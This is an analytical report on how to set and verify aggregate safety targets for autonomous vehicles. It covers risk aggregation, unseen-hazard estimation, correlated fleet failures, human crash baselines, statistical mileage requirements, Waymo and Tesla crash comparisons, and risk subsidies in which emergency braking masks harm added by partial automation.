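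Naval engineers have reached similar conclusions about uncrewed ships. Removing the crew protects the people most exposed, but it may increase the risk to other people, the environment and the ship's mission, because nobody on board can step in when something goes wrong. An official choosing between a crewed and an uncrewed ship therefore has to compare different kinds of risk. Barker, Groom and Hogan (2025), in *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment*, argue that the official needs an overall figure, because risks that are each tolerable can add up to an intolerable one. They cite guidance from the British defence ministry's procurement arm that warns against letting one project use up the entire risk budget.

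Their worked example compares ten illustrative risks for a crewed ship with ten for an uncrewed one. On a conventional risk matrix, the uncrewed ship looks safer because it has five risks in the more serious of the two risk classes that appear in the example, while the crewed ship has six. They then add up the risks, multiplying each event's frequency by its consequence raised to the power of 1.4. The exponent gives extra weight to disasters, so one accident with ten deaths counts as much as about 25 accidents with one death each.

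| | Crewed ship | Uncrewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in the more serious class | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sum if the risks are independent (upper estimate) | 0.0048 | 0.0064 |
| Sum if some risks are linked (upper estimate) | 0.0282 | 0.0068 |

Adding up the risks reverses the ships' safety ranking, but accounting for links between the risks restores the original order. On the crewed ship, an accident that could kill up to ten people makes an even worse one more likely, and counting this link raises the total risk nearly sixfold. The estimates are also very uncertain, and the lower ones still rank the crewed ship as less safe when the risks are treated as independent.

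The example supports adding up risks, because the sum didn't confirm the impression the matrix gave, but it also shows how totals can mislead. All four of the uncrewed ship's injury risks fall into the mildest category, and together they contribute less than a thousandth of its upper total of 0.0064. Nearly all the rest comes from environmental and operational risks, on a scale that treats withdrawing a ship for repair at a naval base as equivalent to between one and ten deaths. Somebody who saw only the totals might conclude that the uncrewed ship was more likely to kill people. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that a single figure can hide which type of risk contributes most to it, and they want it to support detailed assessments, not replace them. Any aggregate target has the same limitation, because it limits the total risk without showing where that risk lies.

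### Estimating what nobody has seen

A fleet's crash record includes the events that engineers missed. But developers don't have that record before release, and it can't give a reliable rate for very rare crashes. In both cases, they have to estimate R(missed), the risk from the missed events, some other way.

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating, from past incidents, the chance that the next one will be of a new type. The estimate is the share of past incidents whose type has appeared exactly once. In Koopman's case with few types, almost every type appears several times in the test incidents, so the estimate is close to zero. In the case with many types, about 990 of the 1,000 test incidents are the only one of their type, so the estimate is about 99 percent. If most incidents in a developer's log are the only one of their type, the developer has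 strong evidence that its list of incident types is far from complete, however long it is.

This estimate has serious limits. It depends on how someone decides whether two incidents are of the same type, and it measures how frequent the missing events are but not how harmful. It also assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the log. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) notes that each software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. A developer who updates a fleet's software every week and sends it into a new city every few months keeps changing the system whose missing hazards they are trying to estimate.

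Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that a developer could monitor unusual situations aggressively and respond to each near miss before a similar event causes a loss. The developer would then argue that the remaining surprises are unlikely to hurt anybody. This argument is promising for hazards that tend to cause near misses before they cause harm. For example, a car may brake late for ten cyclists before it hits the eleventh. Koopman and colleagues add that the developer would also have to consider whether one cause could trigger many edge cases together.

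### When many vehicles fail together

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software and may depend on the same mobile network and remote staff, whereas human drivers can face the same hazard, such as black ice, but each decides separately how to respond. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded after a concert elsewhere overloaded the phone network. Koopman expects power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes to cause similar surges, with many cars needing human help at once. A remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer just to understand one car's situation.

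A fleet can have the same average failure rate whether its failures are spread out over time or happen all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping and needing help on a given day, so an average of one car stops per day. If the cars fail independently, more than five stop on only about one day in 1,700. If a shared cause is responsible for all the failures, the entire fleet stops on one day in 1,000 and no cars stop on the other days.

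One stopped self-driving car may delay an ambulance by a minute, while a thousand stopped by the same emergency could block much of a city while it is still going on. Expected harms still add up when hazards are linked, but the harm from each stop depends on how many other cars have stopped. An engineer who multiplies the severity of an isolated stop by the frequency of stops will therefore underestimate the total harm.

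Barker and colleagues cite a costly precedent in finance. Before the crisis of 2007–2008, banks used a formula called the Gaussian copula to combine the default risks of many debts into a single figure. The formula represented the links between the debts with one parameter and did not capture how the debts really depended on one another.

Shared causes also limit what engineers can learn from a safety record, even one with high mileage. They can learn a great deal about everyday driving from a hundred million miles driven while the power was on, but almost nothing about how the fleet would behave in a blackout. A fleet could stay below its aggregate target for years and then exceed it in an afternoon, so its developer has to analyse and test for simultaneous failures before they appear in the average.

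## How is an aggregate risk target set, and how is it shown to be met?

Engineers have mostly borrowed their methods for setting a numerical aggregate risk target from older industries. The European railway standard EN 50126 includes three. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies them to a car that drives itself on German motorways.

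Under *GAMAB* (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "generally at least as good"), the risk that remains in a new system must not exceed that of the system it replaces. *Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the death rate at about age ten, when people are least likely to die. One technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, because people live with several such systems at once. Under *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, risk below a lower limit needs no further work, and the developer must reduce any risk in between as far as is practicable at reasonable cost.

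EN 50126 gives no values for the ALARP limits. Junietz and colleagues take their values from a firm of consulting engineers, which put the upper limit near the risk of dying on the roads and the lower limit near the chance of being struck by lightning.

| Principle | Deaths per million people per year |
|---|---|
| ALARP, unacceptable above | 100 |
| GAMAB, for a person who travels 4,000 km a year on German motorways | 6.1 |
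| MEM | 2.5 |
| ALARP, no action needed below | 0.1 |

The ALARP limits are a thousandfold apart, so they do little to determine a specific target on their own. But ALARP still requires a developer to keep improving a car that already matches human drivers, whereas GAMAB would let the developer stop there. The MEM allowance is fixed per year, while the GAMAB figure grows with distance, so MEM is looser than GAMAB for anyone who travels less than about 1,600 km of motorway a year and stricter for anyone who travels more.

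Positive risk balance comes from the 2017 report of the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving. Koopman and Widen quote the commission's second rule, under which licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under the third rule, risks that technology cannot avoid may be acceptable if the balance is positive. Positive risk balance is close to GAMAB with human driving as the existing system, but the commission calls for an improvement, while engineers often settle for "no worse".

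People disagree about how much safer than human drivers an autonomous car should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised the idea of deploying cars once they are 10 percent better than human drivers. They also cite a survey study which found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, also arrived at a hundred. He multiplied a factor of ten for uncertainty about how the car will perform by another ten for the way harm may shift between groups of people, using round numbers that he did not derive from data.

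### Different limits for users, passers-by and society

Junietz and colleagues argue that the acceptable risk depends on who bears it. For the car's users, they add the GAMAB and MEM figures to get 8.6 deaths per million people per year, reasoning that users get something in return for a new risk. At that limit, the car could be about 40 percent more dangerous to its users than human driving on the same motorways, which a positive risk balance would rule out.

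Passers-by get no direct benefit, so their limit is much lower, at 0.25 deaths per million people per year. Their exposure grows with the share of cars that are automated, µ, so the limit on each car tightens as the fleet grows:

**Highest allowed rate = 0.0625 ÷ µ deaths per billion km**

At a 1 percent share, the limit is 6.25 deaths per billion kilometres, about four times the present rate on German motorways. At 10 percent it is 0.625, less than half the present rate. Because the limit falls as the share grows, a car could meet it in its first year and exceed it a few years later without changing. By design, the formula excludes the danger from the human drivers whom the automated cars replace. Junietz and colleagues defend this by saying that non-users will credit the cars only with an undeniable improvement. That is a prediction about public opinion, and a passer-by's actual risk might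 be falling while the cars exceed the limit.

For society as a whole, they would accept a slight worsening at first, with about 23 more fatal accidents a year on German motorways, but would require a clear improvement once automated cars dominate. They cite airliners, where each new generation began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. Koopman rejects this approach for cars because the other road users who would bear the extra risk have not consented to it.

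### Building the human baseline

GAMAB and positive risk balance both require a human crash rate for comparable driving. The benchmark should weight human crash rates by where and when the automated fleet drives:

**B = Σᵢ Eᵢ × bᵢ**

As before, Eᵢ is the share of the fleet's miles in condition *i*, and bᵢ is the human crash rate there. The choice of weights Eᵢ can change whether a fleet counts as safer than human drivers. In the 2019 figures that Koopman uses, the US death rate per 100 million miles was 1.10 overall, 0.86 on urban roads and 1.65 on rural roads. A robotaxi fleet that drove only in cities and had 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles would have a death rate 9 percent below the national average but 16 percent above the average for urban roads.

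According to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on state highways outside the Interstate system, the most dangerous type of road, as on the Pennsylvania Turnpike, the safest. That difference is as large as the safety margin that people in the survey study might have tolerated. A developer who compared its car's death rate on the turnpike with that of human drivers on state highways could therefore seem to have achieved the margin with a car that drives no more safely than they do.

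Vehicle age also matters, because a new robotaxi has safety equipment that many older cars lack. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Compared with the newest human-driven vehicles, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, which implies that those vehicles had roughly 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general. Vehicle age therefore explains little of Waymo's reduction in claims, but it could fully explain a reduction of 15 percent.

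Whether to include drunk drivers in the benchmark is a policy choice. Alcohol-impaired driving played a part in 28 percent of the 2019 deaths. If drunk drivers account for a negligible share of miles, leaving them out lowers the benchmark from 1.10 to about 0.79 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet 20 percent safer than the average driver, at 0.88, would then be more dangerous than the average sober driver. Waymo includes all drivers because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is reasonable for this purpose, but meeting the benchmark doesn't show that the car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo also says that nobody has good data on how many miles drunk people drive, so a sober benchmark would require guessing that number.

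The same gap affects weather and time of day. Police reports may record that a crash happened at night, but the traffic counts Waymo uses are annual averages, so it can't calculate a separate night-time crash rate. It adjusts for location by weighting human crash rates according to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cities get little snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data covers driving in snow.

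Even the unit of counting can change the result. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so 3.3 is the right comparison. A fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 70 percent more dangerous if its rate were compared with 1.9.

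### How many miles without a death are enough?

Suppose the target is a rate of λ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−λm). To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a developer has to drive far enough that a fleet at λ would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

**e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ**

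Koopman and Widen use a rate of one death per 74 million miles, which makes the requirement about 222 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives nearly the same rate for 2022, 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Across that range, the requirement is between 214 and 273 million miles. At the urban rate of 0.86 deaths per 100 million miles, it is about 349 million miles.

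The rule applies only to a record with no deaths. Each death raises the mileage needed to show, with the same confidence, that the fleet's death rate is below one per 74 million miles.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 222 million |
| 1 | 351 million |
| 2 | 466 million |
| 3 | 574 million |

A fleet can fail this test by chance even if it is much safer than the target. One with half the target death rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 222 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74 percent chance.

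Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) was an early study of the mileage problem. The distances looked impractical at the time, since a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take ten years to cover 222 million miles. Junietz and colleagues, who cite the study, conclude that nobody can prove statistically that an automated car is safer before it goes on sale. They suggest releasing small numbers at first, watching every accident and near miss, and correcting faults as they appear. The arithmetic is the same today, but fleets are larger, and Waymo's driverless cars covered more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026.

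### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's comparison through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets and excludes freeways. It counts crashes that injured anyone, crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone, and crashes in which an airbag went off, including harm to people outside the Waymo car.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
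|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals account only for chance in Waymo's crash counts and treat the benchmark as exact, which it isn't. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure because, by a federal estimate, 32 percent of such crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74 percent, which is still large. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for the two more severe outcomes, which probably makes its reductions there look smaller than they are.

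Waymo's researchers have published papers on the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports. The update to 271 million miles uses the same methods, but Waymo published it itself. Waymo releases the mileage and the list of crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

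Waymo states, however, that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths with the human benchmark, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. The Arizona newspaper article *Data* describes one death in the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. This death counts toward the total regardless of who was at fault, because the human benchmark also includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

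Even if that were the only death in the record, one death in 271 million miles would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as one per 57 million miles, which is worse than the national average. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles, so a benchmark that counted each vehicle's involvement would be higher and easier to beat. But the benchmark would also have to be adjusted for city streets, where fewer people die per mile, and that would lower it.

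### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same four cities. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

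The results varied by city. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where IIHS cautions that the sample was small. Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco results can be right, because the IIHS count also includes crashes that only damage property, so anyone who quotes a reduction for the city needs to specify the kind of crash.

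The IIHS figure is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from 60 to 76 percent. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Automated-vehicle companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers read 736 crash reports and kept the 22 percent that they thought a human driver would probably have reported to the police. If they had counted 50 percent more driverless Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 53 percent.

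IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not, in general, how far their cars have driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. Its findings are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reports, but you can't tell from the mix whether a company's total is high or low. For most automated fleets, then, nobody outside the company can check whether an aggregate target has been met.

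The precision of Waymo's comparison depends on the number of crashes in the smaller group, and hardly at all on that group's share of national traffic. Waymo is therefore right to reject the objection that its few hundred million miles are tiny beside the 3.2 trillion that Americans drive in a year. A stronger objection is that a robotaxi between fares has nobody inside to be hurt. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82 percent.

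In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman makes the more serious criticism that the industry is claiming success before it has statistical confidence about deaths, though he accepts that it has made some progress towards fair comparisons. His central argument is that even a proven positive risk balance wouldn't be enough, because a fleet that reduces total harm could still break traffic laws or shift harm onto vulnerable people. He also repeats his warning that software updates and new operating areas weaken predictions from past data.

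### From past crashes to future deaths

A crash record describes the fleet that produced it, which may have run older software than the current fleet. Most of Waymo's analysis pools all driverless miles, regardless of software release, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to compare. Recent miles make up most of the pool because the fleet has grown so fast, but a bad new release could still go unnoticed in the pooled crash rate for some time.

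Waymo's cars drive about 3.5 million miles a week and have had roughly one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update tripled that rate, the fleet would have one serious crash every two months or so, and by then the company might have changed the software again. Injury crashes of any severity would reveal the increase sooner, because they would rise from two or three a week to about seven.

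Outsiders can sometimes estimate the rate for recent months from cumulative figures. *Data* gives Waymo's injury-crash rate in Phoenix as 0.58 per million miles over the 68.6 million miles to December 2025, and 0.56 over the 92.1 million miles to June 2026. The difference implies about a dozen injury crashes in those six months, or 0.5 per million miles. That shows no sign of deterioration, but with so few crashes the true rate for those months could be from about 0.3 to 0.9.

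The human benchmark for injury crashes varies more between cities than Waymo's own rate does. The benchmark ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The percentage reduction in a new city will therefore depend heavily on the human crash rate there. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance. The published comparison excludes freeways, and in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

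Deaths are too rare to measure directly, so developers try to predict them from milder crashes. The simplest method assumes that the same fraction of crashes is severe whoever is driving. Waymo's data show that this assumption can be far off. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, of which 58 would have been serious, or one in 18. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but only three were serious.

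Here the error was in the fleet's favour, but it could go the other way. An automated car might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that human drivers cause and still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road. Waymo uses a more sophisticated prediction method, but Koopman and Widen consider its accuracy in predicting deaths still unproven. They add that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and that this could not be predicted from any ratio based on earlier driving.

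Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes of the kind human drivers cause, but it leaves out crashes that only an automated car would cause.

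## What is a risk subsidy, and how can one be detected?

A risk subsidy occurs when one component's safety gain masks harm added by another. As an example, Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars with 10 percent fewer deaths per mile than human-driven cars in comparable conditions. Every automated car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which many older human-driven cars lack, and AEB accounts for the whole improvement. Turning on the automated driver makes the car less safe than driving it by hand, though still safer than the average car.

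Suppose the average fleet has 100 deaths over some distance. Over the same distance, the new car would have 70 deaths if people drove it by hand and 90 with the automation on:

**90 ÷ 100 = (70 ÷ 100) × (90 ÷ 70), or 0.90 = 0.70 × 1.29**

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 10 percent reduction in deaths, which is enough for a positive risk balance. But the newer, better-equipped car alone would cut deaths by 30 percent, and the automated driver raises that lower risk by about 29 percent. Koopman and Widen expect that the public might regard such a claim as a misrepresentation.

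They see this as a possible outcome for partial automation (Level 2), in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road constantly. A system that steers well could still add risk by making the driver less attentive. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer than when driving manually.

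### Comparing the same car with the feature on and off

Engineers can detect a risk subsidy by comparing the same vehicle with the automation feature on and off, on the same roads and with the same drivers. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works in both conditions, so its benefit cancels out and only the effect of the automation remains. A comparison with the average fleet can't separate the two effects, however carefully engineers adjust the human baseline for roads and weather.

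Overall crash rates can mislead because drivers choose when to turn the feature on. Suppose a car driven by hand crashes 20 times per 100 million miles on freeways and 40 times on other roads, and automation raises both rates by 29 percent. If freeways account for 93 percent of the automated miles but only 30 percent of the manual ones, the overall rates are about 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles with automation and 34 without. Automation appears to prevent 19 percent of crashes, even though it raises the crash rate on both types of road.

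Those freeway shares come from a study of real Teslas. Goodall (2023) used that study in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* to correct Tesla's published crash rates. Tesla reported how far its cars travelled between crashes when drivers used Autopilot, its partial automation system, and when they drove by hand with active safety features such as AEB. A crash counted if it set off an airbag or another active restraint. Over the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, the reported crash rate was on average 43 percent lower with Autopilot than when drivers drove by hand with those safety features.

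Goodall adjusted for road type using a study of 3,500 American drivers, who crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas and calculated the crash rates that Autopilot and manual driving would have had with 28 percent of their miles on freeways, the share in that study. For early 2021, this raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles but barely changed the manual rate, from 48.8 to 49.5. Across all quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43 to 10 percent. In individual quarters, its adjusted rate ranged from about 30 percent below the manual rate to 9 percent above it.

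Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners included very few drivers under 25. If Tesla owners had matched the age mix of all licensed American drivers, their crash rates would have been about 11 percent higher. This adjustment applies equally to driving with and without Autopilot, so it doesn't change the comparison between them. Koopman and Widen mistakenly cite the 11 percent as the increase in crashes with Autopilot on rather than off. Goodall estimates that Autopilot slightly reduced crashes, so the paper isn't evidence of a risk subsidy.

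The estimate is too uncertain to rule one out, though. Tesla didn't publish the crash counts and mileages that Goodall would have needed to calculate a margin of error. The road shares came from 28 cars that drove many of their miles in and around Boston. Drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which left some of the riskier moments to manual driving.

The result also depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Goodall based the twofold difference between freeways and other roads on crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. In the same data, crashes that set off an airbag were about as common on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as on other roads (26). With that ratio, Autopilot's advantage would be about 47 percent instead of 10 percent. But at these rates, the whole study would include only about nine airbag crashes, far too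 few to rely on.

Even the manual baseline may be unreliable. In January 2023, Tesla merged its figures for manual driving with and without active safety features and revised its past reports. Autopilot's reported advantage for early 2021 went from 51 percent over manual driving with active safety features to 79 percent over the merged category, although the driving itself had not changed.

In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) found the merged figures hard to explain. They were close to the old rates for driving without active safety features, yet Tesla's automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. The revised figure for early 2020 implies that Tesla owners drove about six times as far without these features as with them. Goodall couldn't tell whether Tesla had classified crashes in an unusual way or left some data out.

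### Separating emergency braking from partial automation

Koopman (2023) told a congressional hearing that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving features improved safety, and he distinguished these features from AEB. IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims, have tested that distinction using Nissan and BMW cars with different combinations of features.

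As Cicchino reports, HLDI compared insurance claims for damage that insured cars did to other people's property. Nissan Rogues with AEB and collision warnings had 8 percent fewer such claims than Rogues without them, and partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same crash-avoidance features had 13 percent fewer claims than BMWs without them. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, brought the reduction to 25 percent, but completing the partial automation with lane centring brought no further reduction.

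Some or all of the extra gain on the BMWs may have come from better AEB rather than from cruise control. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had a better version of AEB, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

For IIHS, Cicchino then examined police-reported crashes in 17 states, looking at the types that partial automation is most likely to prevent. AEB roughly halved the rate at which Rogues rear-ended other vehicles on freeways and similar roads. Rogues that also had partial automation had a rate 26 percent lower than those with AEB alone. But on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system, their rate was 43 percent lower. A feature that is mostly off can't explain such a large difference, so the owners, their headlights or the roads they used probably differed too.

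On freeways, BMWs with partial automation had an 11 percent lower rate of crashes involving unintended lane departures than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention (95 percent interval from 32 percent lower to 17 percent higher). In the institute's announcement, IIHS's president compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats (IIHS, 2024). The studies support his comparison insofar as they found no convincing safety benefit.

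The researchers would probably also have missed a risk subsidy, because they knew which cars had the feature but not when drivers used it. If automation raised the crash rate by 29 percent while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, the overall rate for equipped cars would rise by less than 6 percent, well within the BMW interval. The cars also had early versions of both systems.

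### Tesla's newer comparisons

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets, but the driver must supervise it. According to Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figure for its cars when driven manually with active safety features.

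| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 660,000 | 152 |
| Tesla driven by hand, active safety on | 2.2 million | 45 |
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million | 19 |

These figures split Tesla's headline ratio into two factors:

**8.0 = 3.3 × 2.4**

The cars are 3.3 times better than average without FSD. If the figures were accurate and the driving comparable, FSD would account for the remaining factor of 2.4. On Tesla's own numbers, then, FSD is not a subsidised harm, but the headline ratio greatly overstates its contribution.

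Many criticisms of Tesla's claims concern the factor of 3.3. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off but compared them with a federal figure that included much milder ones. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called Tesla's report misleading marketing. Head Topics' summary of the investigation, *Tesla's FSD Safety Claims Under Fire*, says that counting airbag crashes on both sides would reduce a claimed tenfold advantage to roughly threefold. Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles.

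We can't use Tesla's published rate for cars without active safety features to correct for differences in equipment either. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that those cars are Teslas from before 2014, not new ones with the features switched off. The difference between the two manual groups therefore also reflects everything else Tesla has changed since then.

None of this affects the factor of 2.4, because Tesla counts crashes in the same way whether FSD is on or off. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, and it is better than a comparison with the average American car. Its main weakness is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes eight seconds later, the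 crash counts as manual, which makes FSD look safer and manual driving look more dangerous. Head Topics notes that the US government uses a 30-second window for driver-assistance systems.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, addresses the problem of road type by comparing FSD with manual driving on each class of road. FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the class. If FSD actually raised risk by 29 percent, then even on the class of road with the smallest reduction, drivers would have to use it in conditions less than half as dangerous as when they drove manually. That would be a large bias, though drivers could produce some of it by taking over whenever traffic gets difficult.

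Crash rates should also be separated by road type when comparing one year with another. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, reports that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent in Tesla's reports between November 2025 and October 2026. This change would raise FSD's overall crash rate even if FSD drove as well as before on every road.

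The European figures also favour FSD. Tesla reported no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres with FSD between April and July 2026, and 88 in 429.3 million kilometres of manual driving with active safety features (EVwire, 2026). At the manual rate, FSD would have had eight or nine collisions, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both sets of figures cover the same countries and dates, but no outside body has verified them, according to zecar. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September Tesla was claiming 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres on all roads.

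Regulators have reason to ask for the underlying data. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports that Reuters found Tesla had presented its self-published figures to the Swedish and Dutch authorities, and that researchers considered the figures misleading.

A randomized experiment would provide much better evidence. Tesla could grant a random half of drivers' requests to turn on FSD, then compare crashes over the stretches of road that followed granted and refused requests. Both groups would contain similar drivers, roads and weather. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 29 percent increase in the crash rate would require about 500 crashes in total, or about 490 million miles in each group at Tesla's crash rate for manual driving. Drive Tesla Canada says that owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026, so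 the test would take about seven weeks. Detecting the same increase in deaths would require about 16 billion miles in each group, at the national rate of one death per 74 million miles.

### Cars with no "off" state

Even a perfect comparison of driving with FSD on and off would measure the software together with the person supervising it, so it couldn't show how safe the car would be without that person. A driverless taxi has no manual miles to compare, so engineers have to look for a similar car that people drive by hand.

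Fortune (2026) describes such a comparison for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, some of which had safety monitors on board. The robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Drivers of ordinary Teslas would have had about four over the same distance, based on Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Allowing for chance alone, the robotaxis' crash rate could be from about two to nearly seven times the rate for manual driving.

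The larger problem is that robotaxi reports count trivial scrapes as crashes. In its Waymo study, IIHS kept only the 22 percent of crashes that were serious enough to compare. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would remain, and the excess would disappear. Ordinary Teslas also cover many freeway miles, whereas these robotaxis worked in a city. The excess is a good reason to investigate the automated driver, but it doesn't establish that the automated driver made the cars more dangerous.

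For Waymo, the best available substitute is the insurance comparison with the newest human-driven vehicles, which presumably had much of the same safety equipment. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those vehicles, so their advantage is very unlikely to come from a risk subsidy.

### Are buyers still better off?

In the example, the new car has a risk of 90 with the automation on all the time, but the manufacturer could bring that down to 70 by selling the same car without the automated driver. The manufacturer could reply that the risk subsidy does no harm to its customers, because somebody who trades in an average car still goes from 100 to 90, but that comparison leaves out the new car without the automated driver.

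Which argument holds depends on what buyers would have done without the automation. If it persuades them to replace their old cars, it lowers risk by 10 per buyer. If they would have bought the new car anyway, it raises risk by 20 per buyer. Offering the feature increases total harm once more than a third of buyers would have bought the car without it. If drivers used it for only a fifth of their miles, the new car's risk would be 74, and that threshold would rise to about 87 percent.

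Nissan made AEB standard on the Rogue in 2018 and kept partial automation optional, so buyers could have AEB without the automation. If the automation had added risk, Nissan could not have defended it by pointing to the benefit of AEB. That defence is stronger when the safety equipment is available only as part of a package. BMW's better version of AEB came only with adaptive cruise control or partial automation, and some buyers might have gone without that version if BMW had not offered those features.

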